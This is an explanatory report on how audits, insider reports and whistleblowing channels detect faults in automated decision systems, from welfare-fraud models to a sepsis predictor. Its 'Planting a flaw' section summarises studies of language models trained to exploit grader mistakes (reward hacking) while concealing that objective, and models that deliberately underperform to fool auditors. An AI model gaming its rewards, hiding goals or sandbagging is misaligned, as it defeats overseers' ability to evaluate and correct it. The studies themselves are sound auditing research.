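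*Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (Urman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 128 papers. Of these, 62 studied search, 39 studied recommendations, and 54 included Google Search. The review excluded systems that the public cannot use directly, which removed 35 papers at the final check and would also have removed any audit of the benefits agency's fraud software. Researchers have studied the systems they could access, so there is far more research on search engines than on systems used by welfare offices.

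*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found only a handful of independent audits of working AI systems in the Global South over a decade, and no fully published ones in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines software that interprets DNA evidence, concludes that an audit can meet the official standard and still be inadequate. The number of completed audits is therefore a poor measure of how many faults they caught.

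### Amsterdam measured bias twice

Better evidence comes from systems where somebody had enough data to check whether a harm was real. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 pieces of information to score welfare applications and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home.

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the code through a public records request. Because data-protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and they received the totals. For the original model, the totals show how much depends on the choice of measure:

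| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. A simple relationship explains why it is hard to fix them all:

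share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If the flag rates stayed the same, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged equally often only if 25.8% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong (0.530 × 0.258 = 0.137). The gap on the last measure would then grow from about 6 percentage points to 14.

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, so that the model would learn a weaker link between non-Western nationality and suspicion. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In its public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the new approach's advantages.

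Then the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. The city shelved it in November 2023.

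Some of this probably happened because the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, though chance may have contributed in a pilot of only three months. The model had also replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could no longer compare the two.

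Amsterdam's routine testing found the problem, and outsiders with data confirmed it. If the city had stopped testing after it corrected the model, its last result would have been good. But "wrongly flagged" means an investigator saw no reason to investigate, and the city admitted that staff interpreted this label subjectively, so the measured gap may partly reflect the investigators' habits.

### Rotterdam did not run the test

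Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Rotterdam's municipal audit office examined the city's use of algorithms and warned in 2021 that some of the welfare model's inputs could produce biased results, but it did not measure that risk. The city suspended the model that year.

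Two years later, journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it on anonymised data about residents, using realistic profiles to see how different characteristics affected the score (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites the system as an example of bias against immigrants.

Such a test shows which characteristics raise a score. To show that the model wrongly selected more immigrants, an auditor would also need reliable results from investigations, including those of people with low scores. The Rotterdam findings are therefore strong evidence of how the model treated people, but weaker evidence of how many it wronged.

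### The UK's benefit-advance model

Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that help people through the wait for their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or refuses them.

The DWP tested its AI fraud detection system for bias but was slow to publish the results. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the department reported only that the results "do not present any immediate concerns". The Public Law Project then used a freedom-of-information request to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness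 analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The DWP's fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from each group and how often an official then refused them. The DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the request. A figure of 2 means twice as often as the comparison group.

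| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals, as a share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault, because the model referred them far more often and was right about them less often. For people over 65, the referral figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so the DWP advises caution.

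For non-UK nationals, the finding also depends on the measure. The DWP stresses that officials refused about the same share of referrals in both groups. But if one group is referred 2.27 times as often per request, and referrals are wrong equally often in both groups, that group also gets about 2.27 times as many wrong referrals per request. By Amsterdam's measure, this would have been a serious bias. The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it.

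When an official approved a wrongly referred request, the referral had typically delayed it by one day. A wrong refusal would be more serious, but the assessment cannot detect one because it counts every refusal as confirmed fraud. Officials do not see the score or learn that the model referred the case, and the DWP mixes in some low-risk requests. This keeps officials from simply copying the model, but if they were themselves too suspicious of some group, their refusals would make the model look accurate.

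The DWP could not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questionnaire. It requires answers from at least 70% of a group before it uses the data. Amnesty International calls such systems "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

 

Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. An effectiveness assessment was due to include details of the retraining. The department sent it to MPs in July 2026, according to the title of DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

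In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) relies partly on classified evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A model without that risk factor can still produce a 2.27-fold difference through other information that varies with nationality, just as the health-cost algorithm did not use race as an input.

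In October, an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing another model, to choose existing claims for review.

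In this case the department's routine analysis found the disparities, but outsiders had to use the law to make the first results public.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can check predictions more easily than welfare offices can because they usually learn whether a patient became ill, regardless of what the software predicted. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 stays at their hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

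Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

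This study was an outside check on the provider by researchers who already had the hospital's data. It established that the model performed poorly, but not that it injured anyone, since doctors could still recognise sepsis without an alert. Any harm might have come from staff who assumed that no alert meant no sepsis, or who grew tired of false alarms, and the study did not measure either.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A 2024 Michigan study found a further problem with how people had tested the original. The model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% when they counted just those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Some of the higher score came from treatment decisions that doctors had already made.

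Complaints did not reveal the problem in any of these four cases, whereas people accused by Michigan's MiDAS system had contested its findings on appeal. The four are well documented because someone had data and chose to examine it, so they show that audits can find real faults but not how often they do.

### Planting a flaw

One way to estimate how many faults auditors miss is to have two of them examine the same system separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. The second auditor found 5 of the first one's 12, or 42%. If the second auditor also found 42% of all the faults, the system has 24 (12 × 10 / 5). Together they found 17, so about seven remain.

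The estimate assumes that finding one fault does not make an auditor more likely to find another particular one. If both auditors calculate the same ratios, they will find the same easy faults. With nine faults on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 13, the number they found, so the estimate no longer includes the remaining faults even though nobody has fixed them.

A more direct method is to plant a flaw and see which auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. For example, the model learned from invented documents that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned to conceal this objective.

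Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. The three that could inspect its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. Because only one team was limited to queries, its failure might reflect its skill as well as its access, but the result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues that queries alone are often not enough.

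Later tests were less encouraging. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an automated auditor found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, or 42% when it pooled findings from many investigations. In December 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a game in which some models deliberately underperformed, and auditors could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Briefly retraining a model on a correct answer revealed its hidden ability, but sometimes improved the honest models too, a source of false alarms that a test using only flawed models would not have exposed.

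The detection rate also depends on how the testers plant the flaw. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 language models with hidden behaviours and reports that flaws were easier to detect when models had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations. A team that reports finding 80% of planted flaws may therefore have been tested on flaws that were easy to detect.

None of these percentages carries over to a benefits office. An auditor can question a language model for days, and its answers may reveal something about its training, whereas fraud software returns only a score. In the laboratory, the flaw is inside the model and whoever designed the flaw knows what it is. At the agency, the flaw could be in the contract, the training label, the officials' habits or a letter that goes to an old address. But the agency's software has a fixed list of inputs and is not designed to hide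 anything, which makes some faults much easier to find.

The agency could still borrow the method. A regulator could prepare 20 copies of the fraud software, leave ten alone, and plant a fault in each of the others, such as extra points for one postcode. If an audit firm finds seven of the ten faults, its measured detection rate for faults of that kind is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%. If the firm also reports faults in three of the clean copies, its other findings deserve less trust. The regulator should plant faults in the records and procedures as well, or it will learn only how well the firm inspects software.

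### What audits find well, and what they miss

Audits are best at finding measurable gaps between groups the organisation records. Amsterdam, the DWP and the Michigan researchers all had a score, an outcome and enough cases to compare. Even then, the choice of measure determined whether a gap counted as unfair.

Audits are much worse at detecting an unlawful rule that applies to everyone than at detecting differences between groups. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, but a comparison between groups could have found no difference. Finding such a fault takes a lawyer rather than a statistician, because someone has to read the documents and check whether the law permits the rule.

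Audits can also easily miss the burden on people who give up. If suspended claimants let their claims lapse because they cannot cope with the forms, the agency's records look the same as if fraudsters had been caught and dropped their claims. An auditor would need to check a random sample to tell the difference, as with the claimants who never appealed. Asking people beforehand can also reveal concerns that no measure of wrong flags would capture, such as an objection to the surveillance itself. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

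Harm to groups that nobody records is also hard to find, though clustering can help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined software that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used to choose students for checks. The paper's method groups people by the information available and looks for clusters with unusually high risk scores. Without using ethnicity, it pointed to a real bias, already known from other data, against students with a non-European migration background. Auditors still need other data to find out who is in a high-scoring cluster.

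### Which audits get published

Published audits are not a fair sample of all audits. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* mentions completed but unreleased audits of child-welfare and employment systems in Latin America. Birhane and colleagues describe a law firm that marketed much of its audit work as "privileged and confidential". Amsterdam's openness is also a form of selection. Lighthouse Reports, which had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, thinks the city responded quickly because it had worked hard to make its model fair.

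Different publishers also distort the record in opposite directions. Suppose 30 of 100 audits find a serious harm. If researchers and journalists publish 80% of the audits that find harm and 20% of those that do not, readers will see 24 that report harm and 14 that do not, so 63% of published audits will report harm. If companies publish audits of the same systems at the reverse rates, readers will see 6 and 56, and the figure will be about 10%.

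Medical researchers reduced a similar problem by registering trials before they began. Auditors could likewise list each audit in a public register at the start, giving the system, the measure and the expected report date. Outsiders would still not know how many harms the auditors had missed, but they could count the audits that never produced a public report.

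## What do insiders know that logs and audits miss?

The people who worked on an unpublished audit know what they found. Staff may also know about a test that managers cancelled or a complaint that nobody recorded.

Suppose an analyst at the benefits agency writes to the national audit office in April. She says she reopened 200 files in March and found mistakes in 30. She emailed the results to the head of the fraud team, who told her to leave the software running. None of this is in the agency's log, and an auditor who hadn't heard of her check would not know to ask about it.

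The audit office can test each of her claims:

| The analyst's claim | How to check it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 suspensions were mistakes | Reopen the same 200 files | The error rate for all suspensions, unless she chose the files at random |
| The head of the fraud team knew by 12 March | Get the email and the reply | Whether more senior managers knew |
| Managers had lowered the threshold to meet a savings target | Compare the log with the minutes of their meetings | Whether the lower threshold caused the mistakes |

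An insider report is most useful for establishing who knew about a problem, when they knew, and which documents exist. It cannot establish on its own how common the problem is or what caused it. For example, the manager's email before the Uber crash is evidence that executives received a warning, but not that the failings he described caused the crash.

### How frauds come to light

Most of the figures on insiders come from research on corporate fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 2,402 investigators each described the largest such case they had investigated since January 2024. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, automated monitoring of transactions 3% and external audits 2%. Employees gave 55%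 of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds, more than internal and external audits combined.

The survey included only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it could not include thefts that nobody noticed. Because each investigator described only their largest case, the percentages may also be wrong for smaller frauds.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, drawn from shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 after weak cases were removed. For each fraud, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. Of the cases that companies had not exposed themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial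 regulator, 7%.

The 17% may understate the role of employees. Dyck and colleagues credited a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the energy company Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower, because the newspaper's reporting came first. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people credited in the study. Some of the companies that exposed themselves may also have acted on an employee's warning.

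These figures also don't prove that auditors are bad at finding fraud, because an external auditor's job is to check whether a company's accounts are accurate, not to look for every kind of misconduct. After new US standards gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud in 2002, their share of the cases rose from 6% to 24%. The auditors of New York's hiring software have a similarly narrow task.

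### The frauds that nobody found

Neither set of percentages includes undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's other clients unusually closely. The paper compares how often those companies and companies with other auditors were found to have committed frauds that began before the scandal.

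Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while normal scrutiny exposed it at 1% of the other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, at least 3% of the other companies were committing it too. Then:

share of frauds normally detected ≤ 1% / 3% = 33%

The best estimate was also 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. This is an upper limit, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. But the estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies found that Andersen's audits were about as good as its competitors', which supports this assumption.

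If the same detection rate applied to the earlier study, the 17% of known frauds that employees exposed would be about 6% of all frauds. Employees can therefore expose more known frauds than any other outside check and still miss most frauds.

Regulators could use this method for automated decisions. If one provider's fraud software turned out to have a serious fault, a regulator could closely examine all of that provider's customers and compare the results with ordinary audits of similar agencies. The difference would help show how much ordinary audits miss.

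### Do more reports mean more problems?

There is some evidence that a rise in internal warnings, say from 20 to 50 a year, is a good sign for an organisation. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, all customers of NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

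*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal whistleblowing systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. The article's explanation is that the reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sued.

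This is plausible, but the study was not an experiment. A well-run company might encourage staff to report problems and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance were indeed less likely to use their reporting systems actively. The researchers could not read the text of the reports, so they could not check the allegations. Fines and lawsuits also miss harm that nobody discovered, so a company that hid its problems would look well run.

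The total number of reports is a poor guide to any particular system. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. The benefits agency would need to count warnings about its fraud software separately, and it should not be reassured if there were none.

### From fraud to automated decisions

An employee who sees a colleague forging invoices knows that something is wrong, but automated decisions can harm people even when nobody intends harm and no law forbids it. People who worked on the health-cost algorithm, for example, could have known that it predicted cost without realising that this made it biased. Insiders therefore probably expose a smaller share of such faults than of frauds, though nobody appears to have counted.

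In the ACFE's cases, the employer was the victim and had a reason to want the thief caught. A benefits agency, however, saves money when it wrongly stops a payment, at least until the claimant appeals, so its managers have less reason to welcome a warning.

The fraud research is more relevant to what people do with the software. If a manager hides a bad test result or tells staff to ignore complaints, colleagues can see this is wrong without statistics.

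### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much childcare benefit. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose a whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for the risk of errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials did not learn why a score was high. Until 2018, the software's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

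The best-known internal warning concerned a different part of the scandal, the CAF-11 case. In 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Reports from municipal health inspectors, not risk scores, had prompted the investigation.

The finance ministry later commissioned the accounting firm PwC to trace what had happened to the warning. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and examined the digital files of 53 for its report, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021). The warning came from Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who had become the benefits department's technical coordinator in September 2016. A manager asked her to look into CAF-11 after the national ombudsman had begun an inquiry. She wrote her memo on 10 March 2017, two days after the country's highest administrative court ruled for one of the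 parents.

Palmen concluded that the tax authority had acted reprehensibly. Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior finance minister, later summarised Palmen's criticisms for parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020). Palmen asked how the department could have stopped 300 people's benefits without proper instructions for staff, on the wrong legal basis and without adequate reasons. She also asked why it had left objections unanswered for two years and why managers had appealed against the parent's earlier victory. She advised managers to accept that the complaint was justified, compensate the parents and rethink the department's procedures.

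Palmen sent the memo to a member of the department's management team on 13 March. Another member called it important but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had consulted her about the appeal and that she would have advised against it. In the new version, she wrote only that the department could or should have made a different choice. The edit removed evidence that she had been left out of the decision.

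The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up two working groups. One redesigned the department's procedures, which took until June 2018. The other held talks with a lawyer for some of the parents, but the department refused to compensate parents until they handed over evidence. The lawyer objected that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems. The talks failed, and the managers had still not followed the memo's central advice.

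Nobody had sent the memo to the team's secretary for filing, and it had no date, addressee or signature. In autumn 2018, the tax authority's own auditors looked for documents about CAF-11 on a network drive with about three million files. They searched the names of files and folders but not their contents, and did not find the memo.

An internal review found the CAF-11 investigation unsound, and on 4 June 2019 the then junior finance minister, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. An official who knew Palmen contacted her, and she sent the memo the same day. Officials mentioned it in a draft factsheet, but three days later they replaced the draft with a factsheet on another subject. PwC found no clear explanation, though some interviewees thought the officials had dropped the reference because the memo had never reached the department's top leadership.

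Parliament received the memo only in October 2020, after the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked for it, and Palmen's personal opinions were blacked out. The ministry had not given the memo to the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal because it considered the memo outside the inquiry's request for documents. Palmen testified to the inquiry that November, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

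The memo and the emails about it are strong evidence that the benefits department's managers knew of serious legal faults by 14 March 2017, but they do not establish that ministers knew. The memo concerned only 300 families, so other records were needed to show that the authority had wronged tens of thousands and that its risk-scoring software discriminated.

### Facebook's internal research

Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on misinformation at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September.

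Some of the documents concerned the software that chooses what Facebook users see, which the company changed in 2018 to favour posts likely to attract comments and shares. Its own researchers later warned that the change rewarded angry and divisive material. Even a log of every post the software promoted would not have shown that the researchers had reached this conclusion.

Other documents described research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. On one slide, researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that critics had read the research selectively, and published two of the slide presentations with its own notes. It said that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers. One survey covered 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety. On every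 issue except body image, more of the teenage girls who struggled with it said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

Facebook was right that the choice of group matters. If 500 of 1,000 girls have body image problems and Instagram makes those problems worse for a third of the 500, that is about 167 girls, or one in six of the 1,000. The survey also recorded what girls believed about Instagram's effect on them. To measure the effect itself, researchers would need a comparison, for example with girls chosen at random to stop using Instagram for a month.

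Even so, the documents established that Facebook's researchers had found signs of harm and told colleagues about them, while the public knew little of this work. A harm that affects one teenage girl in six would still be serious. If Haugen's selection was misleading, the company could have shown this most convincingly by letting independent researchers read the rest of the documents.

### What insiders cannot see

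Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This is a fair reason to be cautious about her account of why executives acted as they did, since few people in a large organisation see a whole system, but it does not make the documents less authentic.

When an organisation buys its software, knowledge of the system is split between its own staff and the supplier's. An engineer at the benefits agency's supplier might know that the training data came mostly from claims an older version had flagged, but not that the agency stops payments before anyone investigates. An official at the agency might know that many suspended claimants turn out to be honest, but not how the software calculated their scores. Each could accurately report a problem that seemed minor on its own, but an auditor who interviewed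 both would learn that a model trained on skewed data was cutting off people's income.

Insiders can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. Suppose 19.5% of the agency's flags are wrong, and 40 officials each review 30 flagged files assigned at random. Each official would find about six mistakes on average, but by chance four or five of the 40 would find at least nine, an error rate of 30% or more. If one of them reported that the software had become much worse, the report would be honest but mistaken. The agency could check the claim by combining the results from all 1,200 files.

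Some whistleblowers have something to gain. Stubben and Welch mention the worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will make frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. Others may want to harm a rival or avoid blame for their own part in a problem. But a self-interested report can still be true. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. An early version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that such rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

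The audit office should therefore ask the analyst for her email and the list of 200 files before it considers her motives. If she left out files in which the software had been right, reopening a new random sample would reveal the omission. If the email is genuine, the head of the fraud team received it in March, whatever the analyst's reasons for sending it.

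## Do reporting channels and legal protection work?

The analyst took a risk by writing to the national audit office. The head of the fraud team already knew she had reopened the 200 files and would have suspected her even if the letter had been unsigned. Her colleagues will watch what happens to her warning and her job before they send warnings of their own.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for reporting channels that every member state must put into national law. Suppose that on 1 April the analyst had used a channel inside the benefits agency instead. A sound one would work like this:

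1. Anyone who works for or with the agency can use it. The Directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, former staff, job applicants and suppliers' workers. But it requires internal channels to be open only to an organisation's own workers, so the agency would have to choose to admit the software company's engineers.
2. The analyst can stay anonymous and still answer questions, for example through a web inbox that she opens with a code. The Directive lets each country decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports.
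3. The agency acknowledges the report within seven days, by 8 April. It could also give her the hash of her report, so that nobody can quietly edit it. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a manager wanted a sentence of Sandra Palmen's memo changed, and nobody filed the memo.
4. Someone outside the fraud team investigates. The Directive asks for an impartial person or department, which rules out the head of the fraud team.
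5. The investigator immediately preserves the log entries for the 200 files, the model version, the emails and the minutes. The Directive makes organisations keep records of the reports they receive, but its rules for channels do not mention the evidence behind a report. Without this step, the agency could delete the March entries after six months.
6. Within three months of the acknowledgement, by 8 July, the agency tells the analyst what it has done or plans to do, and why.
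7. If managers reject the findings or miss the deadline, the investigator takes the case to the board. The analyst also knows which regulator to approach, because the Directive makes organisations explain this. She could have gone straight to the regulator.
8. The agency publishes how many reports it received and how it handled them. The Directive does not require this.

The agency could meet the three-month deadline simply by writing on 8 July that it plans to investigate. By then it would have suspended about 1,800 more payments, about 350 of them by mistake at the 19.5% error rate estimated earlier. A good channel therefore needs a faster procedure for ongoing harm. For example, it could let the investigator keep payments running until someone has checked the analyst's figures.

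If the analyst then turned to a regulator, it would have another three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, so she could be waiting until January. The Directive normally protects people who go to the press only if they have already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It makes exceptions for imminent danger to the public and for cases where an authority is unlikely to act effectively, such as when someone may destroy the evidence.

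### What a channel's statistics can show

Member states must send the European Commission yearly figures on reports to authorities, the investigations that followed and their outcomes, if they have such figures centrally. Reports that stay inside an organisation do not appear in them. Suppose the benefits agency published its own:

| Reports about the fraud software | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
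| Received | 40 | 80 |
| Acknowledged within seven days | 36 | 78 |
| Answered within three months | 24 | 68 |
| Confirmed by the investigator | 12 | 20 |

The channel is faster, with 85% of reports answered on time, up from 60%. It also uncovered 20 real problems, up from 12, even though the share of reports that the investigator confirmed fell from 30% to 25%. A manager with a target for the confirmed share could meet it by discouraging unsure staff from reporting.

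The table cannot show how many people noticed a problem but didn't report it, or whether the investigator was right to dismiss the other 60 reports in the second year. An outsider could check the dismissals by reopening a random sample of them, as with the claimants who never appealed.

Retaliation is even harder to detect in one organisation's figures. If 8% of comparable staff normally leave within a year, about three of the first year's 40 reporters would be expected to leave. Even if six left, chance alone would produce that many departures or more roughly one time in ten. The agency also cannot track what happens to people who reported anonymously. A regulator that pooled figures from many organisations would be more likely to notice a pattern.

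### What reporting can cost

In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's well-known study of 216 alleged corporate frauds, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. People who reported quietly and kept their jobs would not be in that group, so the rate among all employees who report fraud is probably lower.

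For AI companies, the evidence consists of individual accounts rather than rates. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, former OpenAI safety researcher William Saunders told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who refused would lose all their equity and that those who signed could not reveal the agreement's existence. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger laws.

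Kokotajlo and Saunders were among 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories also found ordinary whistleblower laws of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes failed.

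A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. The company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she flatly denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern.

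The timing fits her account but does not establish it, because a company can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. OpenAI's account would be more plausible if dated records showed that the male employee complained before she objected to the product, and hers would be more plausible if they showed that managers began looking into her conduct only after she objected. How the company had treated other people accused of the same thing would also matter.

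In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades leading AI companies, credited OpenAI as the only one of seven to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can read a published policy to learn who receives a report and what the company promises, but not whether the company keeps those promises. The executive was dismissed after OpenAI had received that credit.

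### Protection in the European Union

The Directive makes retaliation easier to prove. If the analyst lost her job, she would have to show only that she had made a protected report and had suffered harm. The court would then presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the agency proved that it had a good reason. She would be protected even if she was wrong about the software, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe what she reported. No employment contract can remove these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped her from making a protected report. The Directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report something false.

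However, the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, which include product safety, public health, consumer protection and personal data but not social benefits. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the protection to people who report infringements of that Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that this extension applied only from 2 August 2026, and that until then people who reported such infringements had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

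The extension may not help the analyst yet, because the AI Act's high-risk duties might not bind the agency until August 2030. Until then, a 19.5% error rate may not infringe the Act. The analyst would be safer reporting a breach of data-protection law, for instance if the agency had stopped payments based on income figures it knew were wrong.

The AI Office has its own channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions. The Commission promises feedback within three or six months, the same time limits as in the Directive.

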